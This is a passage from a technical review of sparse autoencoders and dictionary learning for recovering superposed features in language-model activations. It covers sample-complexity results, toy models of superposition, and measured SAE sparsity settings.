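The thresholds so far apply to a decoder that knows the feature directions. For a language model, researchers have to estimate the dictionary and the feature values together from activations alone. In principle, this takes a modest number of samples. But in experiments with known features, standard sparse autoencoders (SAEs) usually learn the wrong directions, even at loads where sparse optimisation with the true dictionary recovers the feature values.

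### Fitting directions and values together

The general problem is called dictionary learning, and it is older than the SAE. Given N activation vectors xᵢ, the usual version looks for a dictionary D and a set of values zᵢ for each vector that minimise

Σᵢ ( ½‖xᵢ − Dzᵢ‖² + λ‖zᵢ‖₁ ), where every column of D has length 1.

Without the limit on column length, lengthening the columns of D and shrinking the values would reduce the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The classical method alternates between solving a lasso problem for each sample with D fixed and adjusting D to reduce the reconstruction error with the values fixed. Each step is easy, but the joint problem is not convex, so the method can settle on a suboptimal solution. An SAE has a similar objective, but its values must come from a single pass through an encoder trained along with D.

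No method can recover the order of the columns or the scale of each feature, because the data stay the same if two columns are swapped along with their features, or if a feature's values are doubled and its column is halved. Below, "recovery" means recovery up to column order and feature scale.

### How many samples determine a dictionary

Hillar and Sommer (2011) proved in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* that enough sparse samples leave only one possible dictionary. They assume that there is no noise, that at most k features are active, and that no two k-sparse vectors produce the same activations. Random directions satisfy the last condition for k up to d/2, which is 2,048 in the running example.

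All samples with the same k active features lie in the k-dimensional subspace spanned by those features' directions. With enough samples from every set of features, any other dictionary that reconstructs them all with k active units must produce the same subspaces, and the intersections of those subspaces determine the individual directions. A rotated dictionary fitted the earlier example of three directions in a plane because, with two active features, every pair of directions spans the whole plane. The subspaces are then identical, so they can't be used to identify the directions.

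The proof uses k + 1 random samples for every possible set of active features. With 100 active features in the running example, that is about 10⁴⁴⁴ samples, which is sufficient but far more than necessary.

A count of equations suggests a much smaller number. Each sample supplies d numbers and adds k unknown feature values, while all samples share the dm unknown entries of the dictionary. There are enough equations if Nd ≥ Nk + dm, or

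N ≥ m / (1 − k/d).

In the running example, this is about 1.03 million samples, with each feature active in about 100 of them. The count assumes the active sets are known, so it is only a rough guide. But Sakata and Kabashima (2013), in *Sample Complexity of Bayesian Optimal Dictionary Learning*, reached the same scaling with the replica method from statistical physics. They found that the best possible learner needs a number of samples that grows only in proportion to m, if k is less than d. They also found a critical value of δ above which the learner's probability concentrates only on the correct dictionary, which they take as a sign that a fast message-passing algorithm might find it.

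Results for practical objectives are weaker. *Sparse and spurious* (Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach, 2014) proves that, with high probability, the sparse coding objective has a local minimum near the true dictionary, even with noise. This does not guarantee that an algorithm started elsewhere will reach that minimum. The proof also assumes low cumulative coherence, meaning that the sum of the overlaps between one direction and any k others must be small. With 100 active features in the running example, that sum is about 6 for random directions, which is far too large for a condition of this kind.

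### When the objective prefers a wrong dictionary

More samples don't help if the wrong directions give a lower training objective than the true ones. Suppose "animal" and "dog" have perpendicular directions a₁ and a₂, each with value 1 when active, and "dog" is active only when "animal" is. The true dictionary represents a dog with two active units and an ℓ1 norm of 2. If a dictionary replaces a₂ with (a₁ + a₂)/√2, it can reconstruct the dog exactly with a single unit of value 1.41. The penalty is then lower, so the wrong dictionary achieves a better objective, which is a form of absorption.

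In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) derives a general condition behind such cases. At an optimum, no feature is active only when another one is. More precisely, the cosines between one feature's direction and the others limit which values the other features must take while the first is off. Sparse, independent features meet the condition at any angle, but two features with similar directions may fail it if they are never off together. Hillar and Sommer's theorem avoids this problem by assuming that every combination of features occurs, which is not true of real text.

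### Shrinking and vanishing features

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked when an SAE recovers the true features. Their SAE has no bias or sparsity penalty and uses the same weights to encode and decode: ẑ = ReLU(Wx) and x̂ = Wᵀẑ. They argue that if the feature directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, the best W has the true directions as its rows. The SAE then computes each feature's value from the inner product of x with that feature's direction, so interference from other features distorts the values.

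In one example from Cui and colleagues, one feature has its own dimension and two others share a second dimension in opposite directions. The true values are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, but the SAE returns 0.5, 0.2 and 0, an effect they call shrinking. The strongest feature now appears weaker than the first. Their other example uses the earlier arrangement of three directions at 120 degrees. True values of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 become 0.3, 0 and 0, so two features vanish.

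These examples combine two problems. In the first example, the layer has lost the information, because the values (0.5, 0.2, 0) produce the same activations as the true ones. No decoder could do better without knowing more about the features. In the second, no decoder can recover the true values either, but sparse optimisation would return 0.4, 0.2 and 0, keeping the second feature, which the SAE drops.

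The formula for the best weights is also approximate. The proof shows that the average reconstruction error is zero, which does not guarantee that the loss is at a minimum. For the three directions in the plane, if one input in ten has two equally strong features and the rest have one, making all the weights about 1.3% larger lowers the loss. The correction is small in this example, and the features still shrink.

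Cui and colleagues prove full recovery only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost every input has at most one active feature. Their theorem also requires that no two directions have a positive overlap. Since d dimensions can hold at most 2d such directions, the theorem could cover at most 8,192 features in the running example, far fewer than a million. They note that encoders with a cutoff can tolerate some positive overlap. In their simulations of 200 features in 20 dimensions, each SAE unit responded to fewer true features as the features became sparser.

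The proposed remedy is to change the SAE's loss. If e = z − ẑ is the error in the feature values, the reconstruction loss differs from the squared error in those values by eᵀ(AᵀA − I)e. Weighting each activation coordinate separately in the loss changes AᵀA, which can reduce the difference. Coordinates that seem to mix more features get less weight, with low variance used as a sign of mixing. No weights can remove the difference in general, because the reweighted matrix still has rank at most d, while the identity has rank m.

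On the 12 layers of Pythia-160M, a small language model, reweighting raised the average interpretability score from 76.1% to 79.8%. The score measures how well a language model can predict a unit's activity from a written description of the unit. A higher score means the units are easier to describe, but they may not match the model's features.

### Separating the encoder from the dictionary

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran the most detailed tests of where recovery fails. They generated data from random dictionaries, with active values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They scored each method by pairing its units with the true features and averaging the correlations across pairs, so a perfect score is 1.

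Their reference decoder knew the true dictionary and solved the lasso for each input with FISTA, an iterative algorithm that alternates small corrections with soft thresholding. They varied the width for 50, 100 and 200 features with 3, 5 or 10 active. The reference decoder changed sharply from poor to nearly perfect recovery around

δ = 2 · (k/m) · ln(m/k).

For 10 active features out of 100, the rule gives a width of 46. The sharp formula for basis pursuit gives 33, or 27 if the features are non-negative, so the rule is somewhat conservative. Alternating dictionary learning, with FISTA for the lasso step, showed the same transition at somewhat larger widths. The SAEs improved with width but levelled off at correlations of 0.2 to 0.5.

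More data did not help the SAEs either. With 100 features, 10 active and 47 dimensions, dictionary learning improved from about 0.5 with 100 samples to 0.98 with 1,000. ReLU SAEs and TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest units, stayed at 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 samples. An SAE with JumpReLU units, which output zero below a learned cutoff, got worse with more data. The best linear map for the true dictionary would explain 47% of the variance, a correlation of about 0.69. The SAEs did worse, so the limits of a single pass can't fully explain their scores.

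To find why the SAEs failed, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. The correlations stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4, compared with 0.75 to 0.95 for dictionary learning. Adjusting the penalty helped only modestly. The dictionary columns had the right lengths but pointed in the wrong directions, so replacing the encoder could do little to improve recovery.

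TopK SAEs were an exception in small problems. In another experiment with 100 features, their columns had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true directions, and their correlation was about 0.87. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.35 to 0.45 from the test of sample size. Dictionary learning improved from 0.87 to 0.94 in five rounds when it started from the TopK dictionary, but took about 50 rounds to get that far from a random start.

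At larger sizes, every method that had to learn the dictionary failed. With 10,000 features, dictionary learning fell to about 0.3, while the reference decoder stayed at 0.95 or higher. With 5,000 features and 10 active, a ReLU SAE activated about 120 units per input, of which about one was correct. A TopK SAE activated the right number of units, but only 3% of them were correct.

These large tests used only 5,000 training samples. A dictionary with at least 5,000 columns can store every sample as its own column and reconstruct each one with a single active unit. Such a dictionary is useless, but it is sparser than the true one. The results at 5,000 and 10,000 features are therefore weak evidence about whether these methods could succeed with enough data.

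Barin-Pacela and colleagues then compared the methods on real language models, where the true features are unknown. They trained simple classifiers on each method's output for eight text classification datasets:

| Model | Dictionary learning | SAE | Raw activations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M, 2,048 units | 92.38% | 92.21% | 92.21% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 16,384 units | 95.79% | 94.63% | 95.62% |

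On Gemma, dictionary learning beat the SAE on all eight datasets by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points, but it barely beat the raw activations. The test shows that the method is practical at this size. However, a classifier can combine many wrong directions into a correct answer, so its accuracy is weak evidence that the directions are right.

### Near-perfect reconstruction without recovery

A shortage of data can't explain the failures in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026), which used 262,144 training samples. The experiment had 256 features with random directions in 64 dimensions. Each feature was active on one sample in 32, with values between 1 and 2, so about 8 features were active at a time. In some settings, certain features could be active only when a "parent" feature was, which lowered the average number of active features to as few as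 4.

Plascencia trained 200 ReLU SAEs with an ℓ1 penalty, 20 in each of ten settings. Full recovery required every feature to have its own unit, with a cosine of at least 0.95 between the feature's direction and the unit's. No SAE achieved this, and only 215 of 51,200 possible matches (0.42%) met the standard. The median feature's best match had an average cosine of 0.47 to 0.73, depending on the setting, compared with about one third for random directions.

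Yet the average reconstruction error was about a tenth of a percent of the signal or less. The SAEs used far too many active units, at least 75 per sample on average, although some may have been barely above zero. Almost any 64 directions can reconstruct any vector in 64 dimensions exactly, so good reconstruction with that many active units is no evidence that the directions are correct.

Doubling the length of training changed almost nothing, but doubling the number of units to 512 raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%. Plascencia also trained 3,300 SAEs with a faster, more standard optimiser, covering a full grid of settings. None recovered the dictionary, although a third had only 128 units, too few to do so. The best setting matched 4.6% of the features. All of these experiments used the same random dictionary and the same basic SAE design.

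This layer is well inside the range where sparse optimisation can recover the features if their directions are known. The sharp formula gives a threshold of about 23 active features, or 17 for a decoder that doesn't assume the values are non-negative. There was also plenty of data, as each feature without a parent was active in about 8,000 samples.

It is not inside the range for a single pass. The earlier formula for random directions and values of 0 and 1 gives very low thresholds for this experiment and for the main small test by Barin-Pacela and colleagues:

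| Experiment | Width | Features | Active | Single-pass threshold | Sparse optimisation threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barin-Pacela and colleagues | 47 | 100 | 10 | about 2 | 17 to 25 |
| Plascencia | 64 | 256 | 4 to 8 | about 2 | 17 to 23 |

The formula is only approximate for layers this small, but a direct calculation leads to the same conclusion. With 8 active features in Plascencia's experiment, interference on each plain reading has a standard deviation of about 0.54. Even with the true directions, a cutoff of 1 would let through about eight inactive features per sample and miss one or two active ones.

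This may explain the failure. An encoder that can't identify the few active features has to use many units to reconstruct the activations well, and with many active units, almost any set of directions can do so. The sparsity penalty then only weakly favours the true dictionary. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

### The amortisation gap and iterative encoders

An SAE uses one trained encoder for all inputs, which statisticians call amortised inference. The amortisation gap is the difference between the encoder's output and the result of optimising separately for each input. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt proved in 2025 that SAEs have such a gap.

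The gap can be small on familiar inputs but large on new combinations of features. In a three-feature example, Barin-Pacela and colleagues trained an SAE on inputs where features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3 were active together, but never 1 and 3. Adding a layer to the encoder made recovery almost perfect on the familiar pairs. The SAE still assigned inputs with features 1 and 3 to the pairs it had seen, so the more powerful encoder had fit the training patterns better without learning to decode new combinations.

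Iterative encoders are meant to close the gap by making several passes. The matching-pursuit SAE, which Costa and co-authors introduced in 2025, picks the unit that best matches the activations, subtracts its contribution and repeats on what remains. This prevents two similar units from both accounting for the same part of the input. But it never revises a value, so if two features have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and values of 1 and 0.8, it assigns them 1.4 and 0.6. FISTA adjusts both values together and, with a small penalty, gets close to the correct ones.

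Vompa's IHT-SAE, the SAE with correction rounds described earlier, corrects all the values at once in each round, so it can drop a wrongly chosen unit. On the image model CLIP, replacing activations with a single-pass reconstruction raised the loss by 0.056. Eight correction rounds reduced the increase to 0.023, and matching pursuit with 32 steps reduced it to 0.020. Matching pursuit was also the one-at-a-time method that did best on Qwen3-4B, where even four correction rounds made almost no difference. Each correction round takes about as much compute as a full TopK pass, and 32 steps of matching pursuit take about as much as 16 rounds.

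### Competing explanations

Researchers disagree about why SAEs learn the wrong dictionary. Barin-Pacela and colleagues mainly attribute the failure to dictionary learning rather than the encoder, although they call the encoder the bottleneck in an appendix. Their swap shows that the finished dictionary is bad, but the encoder may still be at fault because it helped to produce that dictionary during training. Dictionary learning succeeded on the same small problems by solving for the values properly at each step, which suggests that the encoder matters.

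The single-pass threshold can't fully explain why the SAEs levelled off. For 3 active features out of 200, the formula requires about 67 dimensions, or a δ of 0.34, but Barin-Pacela and colleagues report that their SAEs levelled off at every δ, including high ones. Poor optimisation or the choice of SAE design could also be responsible, and TopK's better results in small problems favour the design explanation.

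The tendency to merge related features is less likely to explain the failures in these experiments. Plascencia followed a protocol from Lionel Levine's MAIS research agenda that includes the parent features to test for merging, and found no units that met its strict definition of merged. Recovery failed just as completely when all the features were independent. Plascencia leaves open whether the cause is the encoder, the large number of features, the finite sample or the training path.

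Theorists also disagree about how sparse features must be for recovery. Cui and colleagues prove recovery only when features almost never occur together. Dorrell cites a 2025 result by Tang and colleagues that, with enough sparsity, only the true features minimise an approximate version of the SAE loss. Neither result establishes whether training reaches the minimum.

Two experiments would help settle whether the single-pass encoder is the main problem. The first would run alternating dictionary learning on Plascencia's data, where it should succeed if the encoder is the main problem. The second would train SAEs on plenty of data with only one or two active features per input, few enough for a single pass to decode. If the SAEs still learned the wrong directions, the encoder's limited decoding power could not be the cause.

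## Which features a trained network stores and can use

A decoder can recover only the features that a layer has learned to store. Training can leave some features out, and it may store so many that they become unreadable. Small networks trained on artificial features show what determines which features are stored. These networks also have sharp transitions that are easy to confuse with the transition in compressed sensing.

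### Dropped, dedicated or shared

The toy model of Elhage and colleagues rebuilds the feature values as ẑ = ReLU(AᵀAz + b). Each feature is active with probability p and then takes a value between 0 and 1. Training picks A and b to minimise the average of

Σᵢ Iᵢ(zᵢ − ẑᵢ)²,

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error in feature i costs. If the direction aᵢ ends up with a length near 0, the network has dropped the feature.

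Without the ReLU, the loss behaves like

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖aᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩², with the second sum over all pairs i ≠ j.

Storing a feature lowers the loss through the first sum, and every overlap between features raises it through the second. The increase from overlaps is large enough that storing more than d features never lowers the loss overall. The ReLU changes this because it sets negative readings to zero, so a negative overlap adds no loss when only one feature is active. A negative bias does the same for small positive overlaps. As features get rarer, inputs with at most one active feature account for most of the loss, so sharing a dimension adds little to it.

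Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 20 features and 5 dimensions, making each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. When all features were always active, the network gave each of the five most important features its own dimension and dropped the rest. When features were active less often, it began to store others in pairs with opposite directions, starting with the less important ones. At high sparsity, every feature shared dimensions with others.

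### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case can be solved by hand. Suppose that two features have values 0 or 1, and that the second is r times as important as the first, with r at most 1. The network can give its single dimension to the first feature and drop the second, which costs rp on average. Or it can store the two in opposite directions, as in the earlier example with x = z₁ − z₂, and miss both whenever both are active, at an average cost of (1 + r)p². Shi and colleagues work out the case r = 1, where the two costs are p and 2p². In general, sharing is better if

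p < r/(1 + r).

The boundary is at p = 1/2 for equally important features, 1/11 if the second is a tenth as important, and 1/101 if it is a hundredth as important. A rare feature therefore needs little importance to be stored. If active values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as in the toy model, the boundary moves to 2r/(1 + r), because the error when both features are active is only the smaller of the two values.

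At the boundary, the second feature's direction in the best dictionary jumps from 0 to −1, although the loss is continuous. Elhage and colleagues found this jump both in their calculations and in trained networks. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind exactly solved the case without a bias and found that the best weights change smoothly in some regions, which makes the boundary less sharp. McGrath also found that when features are both important and often active, both directions can be about 1/√2, and the network then returns the average of the two values for each feature. With equal importance and weights fixed at these values, averaging gives a lower loss than opposite directions when p is above 4/7.

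### Why this is not the compressed sensing transition

The jump in the toy model happens when one dictionary's average loss falls below another's. The compressed sensing transition is the point at which a decoder stops recovering whole vectors encoded with a fixed dictionary. The jump depends on feature importance and can occur with just two features in one dimension. The compressed sensing transition doesn't depend on importance, and it becomes sharp only as the problem grows.

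Neither transition implies the other. If two equally important features each have p = 0.4, training stores both, but on the 16% of inputs where both are active, no decoder can recover them because the activations look like those of an empty input. If p is instead 0.05 and the second feature is a hundredth as important as the first, training drops the second feature, even though storing the two in opposite directions would have allowed perfect decoding on 99.75% of inputs.

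### Many features of equal importance

Cowsik, Dolev and Infanger (2024), in *The Persian Rug*, solved the toy model for a large number of equally important, independent features, with separate weights for writing and reading. In their trained networks, every feature had nearly the same reading strength and bias, and the interference on each reading behaved like normally distributed noise. The loss then depends only on that shared strength and bias and the size of the noise. They also built a dictionary by hand that minimises the noise. Its weights look like a Persian rug, and it matched the trained networks' loss.

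For sparse features, the variance of this noise is at least about ρ/3, where the load ρ is the number of active features per dimension. The network recovers almost nothing when the load is far above 1. When the load is far below 1, the loss per feature is of order p²/δ, up to logarithmic factors. Since ρ = p/δ, the error per active feature is roughly proportional to the load and does not appear suddenly at a threshold. In the running example with 100 active features, one pass loses up to 29% of the squared feature values according to the denoising formula given earlier, while basis pursuit would recover the features exactly.

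Cowsik and colleagues also proved that, when features are sparse, no other function applied to each reading separately can improve on the ReLU by more than a constant factor, and neither can any rule that keeps only some of the readings. Most of the remaining error is in the features' values, not in which features are active.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, proved upper and lower bounds for a variant that raises each reading to an odd power q instead of applying a ReLU. They measured how much the network reduces the squared error compared with always returning zero. The reduction is of order pd with perpendicular directions and reaches order pd^q with superposition, as if the layer had d^q dimensions, if p is at most about 1/d^q. For more frequent features, the upper and lower bounds differ, so the true rate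 is unknown. The theorem also requires more than d^q features, which is 69 billion for q = 3 and a width of 4,096, so it doesn't cover the running example.

### Slow training that looks like superposition

Rare features appear in few training batches, so their directions take longer to settle. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained toy models with 20 features and 20 dimensions, enough for each feature to have its own. After 1,500 steps, about 8% of features appeared to share a dimension when each was active 5% of the time, compared with 82% when each was active 1% of the time. After 8,000 steps, none did, and the loss was close to zero.

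Bal's results for networks with more features than dimensions need correcting. Bal's score, ‖aᵢ‖²/Σⱼ⟨aᵢ, aⱼ⟩², is meant to be the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself, but the measure of Elhage and colleagues has ‖aᵢ‖⁴ in the numerator. Without the extra factor of ‖aᵢ‖², a dropped feature can score 1, which is how Bal's table can report that 100% of 160 features have their own dimension in a 20-dimensional layer. The error also explains a supposed new regime of "diffuse sharing", in which 160 features each scored about 0.08. Their average squared length was 1.40, so the correct value is about 0.11, close to the 0.125 that each would get from an equal split of 20 dimensions. In the test with 20 features, the score could also have counted a perpendicular direction as shared because it was too long. The 82% figure may therefore overstate the overlap, but the overlap still disappeared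 with more training.

### The argument from use by later layers

A network can be expected not to overfill its layers, because a feature affects the model's behaviour only if later layers use it, and a later layer reads with a linear map and a nonlinearity. The number of active features in use should therefore stay below the single-pass threshold, which is 62 in the running example. Basis pursuit works up to 373, so anyone who knew the dictionary could decode everything the model uses. This argument builds on the point, made by both Elhage and colleagues and Garg and colleagues, that later layers can easily use linearly accessible features.

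A network can use features that it can't recover individually. For instance, a neuron could respond to fifty dog breeds through a direction they share, without distinguishing between them. A layer affects the output only through what comes after it, so features that no later layer uses matter only through the interference they add. They still count towards the load, even though they don't need to be recoverable.

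The claim about how later layers read is accurate for one neuron but not for a whole transformer layer. A block of neurons adds up many thresholded readings, so it can combine several noisy tests of the same feature. An attention head, which moves information between tokens, can also pool readings from different positions. If "this text is in French" is active at 16 tokens whose other features are unrelated, averaging the readings cuts the typical interference to a quarter. A layer would have to be 16 times as wide to get the same effect at a single token. The lower bound of Garg and colleagues covers a single reading of each feature, not these combinations.

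The step to the threshold is the weakest, because 62 is the limit for identifying all million features without a single error on most inputs. A network needs only a low average loss. To see how much this tolerance is worth, consider one neuron that reads one feature in the running example. Suppose that directions are random and active values are 1, and set the neuron's cutoff so that it gives one false alarm for every ten real occurrences. It then misses the following share of the real ones:

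| Active features | Real occurrences missed |
| --- | --- |
| 62 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 2% |
| 200 | 34% |
| 373 | 74% |

Tolerating errors raises the practical limit from 62 active features to somewhere between 100 and 200, which is still below the limit of basis pursuit. The cutoff has to be strict because the features are rare. With 100 active features, each one is on for one input in 10,000, so even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce 100 false alarms for every real occurrence.

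Training can limit how many features a network stores, but it does not always prevent overfilling. Bal's model had 8 dimensions and 32 features of declining importance, each active 5% of the time. Training dropped the ten least important features and kept the other 22. In contrast, Cowsik and colleagues found that training treated equally important features equally across the range of sparsity and width they tested. When such a layer has too many active features, they all become noisy.

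### Refining estimates over several layers

A model with dozens of layers might also clean up its features gradually. Cowsik and colleagues note that errors tend to grow as a computation gets longer. They conjecture that networks must therefore do at least one of four things: compute on superposed features without separating them, separate them over several layers, keep the computations simple, or actively correct errors.

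Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proved in *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery* that a transformer with suitable weights can perform iterative sparse decoding. Each layer performs roughly one round of correction and thresholding, and the error shrinks geometrically as layers are added. Transformers that they trained on such problems clearly beat standard iterative methods and could also handle measurement matrices that changed from one problem to the next, which earlier learned decoders generally could not.

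However, the sparse vector in these experiments is the solution to a problem given in the prompt. The prompt supplies the measurement matrix, and each example in the prompt is as long as the unknown vector, so the network has room to hold a full estimate. A model that decoded its own superposed features would have to store the dictionary in its weights and apply a threshold to a million readings in every round. A 4,096-wide transformer layer typically has about 16,000 neurons, so it could refine a small part of the features at a time but could not run the full algorithm with one neuron per feature. Liu and colleagues show that a transformer can learn iterative decoding, but this is only weak evidence that language models apply it to their own activations.

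### Computing new features

Later layers compute new features as well as reading existing ones. Elhage and colleagues trained a network to return the absolute values of 100 sparse features using 40 neurons. The obvious method takes two neurons per feature, one for each sign, so 40 neurons would handle only 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, many of them shared neurons. In some cases, one neuron caused a feature to interfere strongly with another feature's output, and a second neuron pushed that output below zero, so the final ReLU set it to zero.

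Training does not always find such solutions. Shi and colleagues review a dispute over networks with 50 neurons trained to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features. Braun and co-authors reported in 2025 that one such network had a lower error than it would have had by computing 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest. Bhagat and co-authors later traced this advantage to the task itself, which mixed the features linearly, and found that it vanished when they removed the mixing. On the unmixed task, a network trained on squared error computed half of the features and ignored the rest. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained it on the fourth power of the error instead, it spread the error almost evenly across the features and used five to seven neurons for each one. Whether a network computes in superposition can therefore depend on how heavily its loss penalizes large errors.

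A layer can compute far fewer new features than it can store. Micah Adler and Nir Shavit considered an architecture that must be able to compute any list of N logical ANDs, each of which is true when two particular input features are both active. Shi and colleagues explain Adler and Shavit's 2024 result by counting bits. The weights have to specify which output goes where, and there are N! possible orders, so this takes about N log₂ N bits. A few d × d weight matrices with a fixed number of bits per weight hold on the order of d² bits, which limits N to the order of d²/log d. Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to this limit for inputs with at most two active features.

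In the running example, a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with 16 bits per weight holds 268 million bits, enough to specify about 12 million ANDs, so the assumed million features fit. But the limit rules out the exponentially large numbers of features that storage alone would allow, at least when a few layers compute those features in no particular pattern. It doesn't apply to a single network with a regular task. For example, Hänni and co-authors proved in 2024 that one layer can make every AND of two features readable at a width of order (log m)⁸, where m is the number of features, though (log m)⁸ is about 25 billion for a million features.

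Known methods for repeated computation also need far sparser inputs than reading does. Hänni and co-authors sketch a proof that a network can imitate a circuit n units wide, with at most k of them active, if the network's width is of order n^(2/3)k² times logarithmic factors. If we ignore those factors and the unknown constant, a 4,096-wide network could imitate a circuit of about 33,000 units with two active, but only 4,096 units with four active, which is no better than one neuron per unit. These figures apply to one construction, and better ones may exist, so the result doesn't prove that a network can't compute with more active features.

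These results limit the total number of features, m, while the rest of the argument concerns only the number active at once, k. The threshold for sparse optimisation falls as m grows, but it can't fall very far if m can't be much larger than the number of weights that compute the features. With 12 million features instead of one million, the threshold would still be about 256 active features. Whether real layers stay below that depends on how many features are active on a typical token, which theory alone doesn't determine.

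## What has been measured about sparsity in language models

Nobody has counted the active features in a language model, because that would require knowing what its features are. Researchers have published a few indirect estimates, along with the settings of many sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which are easy to mistake for measurements. The most useful estimate comes from two small models, where an SAE with about 33,000 units works best with around 200 of them active per token. Every SAE also leaves part of the activations unexplained, and a larger dictionary only partly reduces this error.

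### Published dictionaries

In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI were the first to apply sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to their latest commercial models, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4, according to *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025). Anthropic's largest SAE had 34 million units and OpenAI's had 16 million. In Anthropic's SAEs, fewer than 300 units were active on an average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations.

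Newer SAE releases cover models with public weights. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of Google's five Gemma 3 models, with up to a million units at four layers of each model. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, covers every layer of seven models. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on the instruction-tuned versions of three Qwen3 models.

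The "millions" in that title is the total number of units across several hundred SAEs, each with at most about 65,000 units, rather than a count of distinct features. When McDougall and colleagues combined SAEs from different layers, they found that many units represented more or less the same concept. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely move from their random starting values score close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations, so good scores don't show that the units are the model's features.

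The table lists SAEs for the residual stream, the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output. Its last three rows come from two papers. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied what SAEs fail to explain, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, varied L0 to find the best value. The widths of the Gemma and Llama models come from their public configurations.

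| Source | Model | Layers | Width | Units | L0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 270M | four | 640 | 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 |
| McDougall and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | four | 5,376 | 16,000 to 1 million | 10 to 150 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3.5-2B | all | 2,048 | 32,768 | 50 or 100 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B | all | 4,096 | 65,536 | 50 or 100 |
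| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3.5-27B | all | 5,120 | 81,920 | 50 or 100 |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3-30B-A3B, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | all | 2,048 | 32,768 or 131,072 | 50 or 100 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-1.7B | all | 2,048 | 16,384 or 65,536 | 80 or 160 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | first nine | 4,096 | 65,536 | 160 |
| Engels and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 3,584 | 16,000 to 1 million | about 60 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Gemma 2 2B | 5 | 2,304 | 32,768 | varied, best near 200 |
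| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | Llama 3.2 1B | 7 | 2,048 | 32,768 | varied, best near 200 |

The table leaves out the share of variance unexplained, which McDougall and colleagues and He and colleagues give only as curves. Comparing it across models would be difficult anyway, because a few extreme activations can dominate it. Before training, the *Qwen-Scope* team removed activations of extremely large norm, which occurred most often on the first token of a text in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. If one token in a text of 1,024 has activations 100 times as long as the others, that token accounts for about 91% of the total squared length, and a single unit can reconstruct it. Such extreme values may be why Vompa's SAE explained 99.9% of the variance in Qwen3-4B with only 32 active units.

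The share of variance can also miss differences that affect the model's predictions. He and colleagues found that L0 had little effect on the share of variance, but a higher L0 generally reduced the harm to the model's predictions when they replaced its activations with the SAE's reconstruction.

### Why L0 is not a measurement of k

An L0 of 100 does not mean that 100 features are active. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest units on every token, so whoever trains it sets L0 directly. In other designs, the trainer controls L0 through a penalty. McDougall and colleagues use

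λ · (2/L\*) · (‖ẑ‖₀ − L\*)²,

where ‖ẑ‖₀ is the number of active units and L\* is the number the trainer wants. The penalty grows if there are too many active units and also if there are too few. This is how one layer of Gemma 3 can have SAEs with L0 values of 10, 50 and 150, although the number of features active in the layer is the same for all three.

A TopK SAE also hides any variation in sparsity between tokens, because it gives a comma as many active units as a rare technical term. JumpReLU SAEs let the number vary, but around an average that the trainer chose.

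### What a wrong L0 does to the features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained SAEs on artificial data with known, perpendicular feature directions, so the features did not interfere with each other. The smallest test had five features in 20 dimensions, with two active on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions. Another SAE started at the correct directions but had an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from those directions, and the units for the other four features each gained a component in the direction of the feature they occurred with. If that feature instead tended to be absent when the others were present, the component was negative.

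The cause is the reconstruction error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove this for two perpendicular features and an SAE that can activate only one unit at a time. In their example, feature 1 occurs alone on 40% of inputs and together with feature 2 on another 40%. Feature 2 never occurs alone, and both features have value 1 whenever they occur. If the SAE's units point along the true directions, it has to omit one feature whenever both occur, so its average squared error is 0.4. If its second unit points along a₁ + a₂ instead, it can reconstruct every input exactly. The limit on active units therefore favours the same wrong dictionary that the ℓ1 penalty favoured in the earlier example of "animal" and "dog".

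A larger test used 50 features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. An SAE limited to 5 active units reached a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit. Researchers usually compare SAE designs by reconstruction error at a given L0, which here would have led them to reject the correct dictionary.

Too high an L0 also produced mixed features, but many units remained correct, whereas too low an L0 affected every unit. The damage from a high L0 was also easier to reverse. When L0 fell from 20 to 11 during training, the SAE ended up with the right features, but when L0 rose from 2 to 11, many features stayed wrong.

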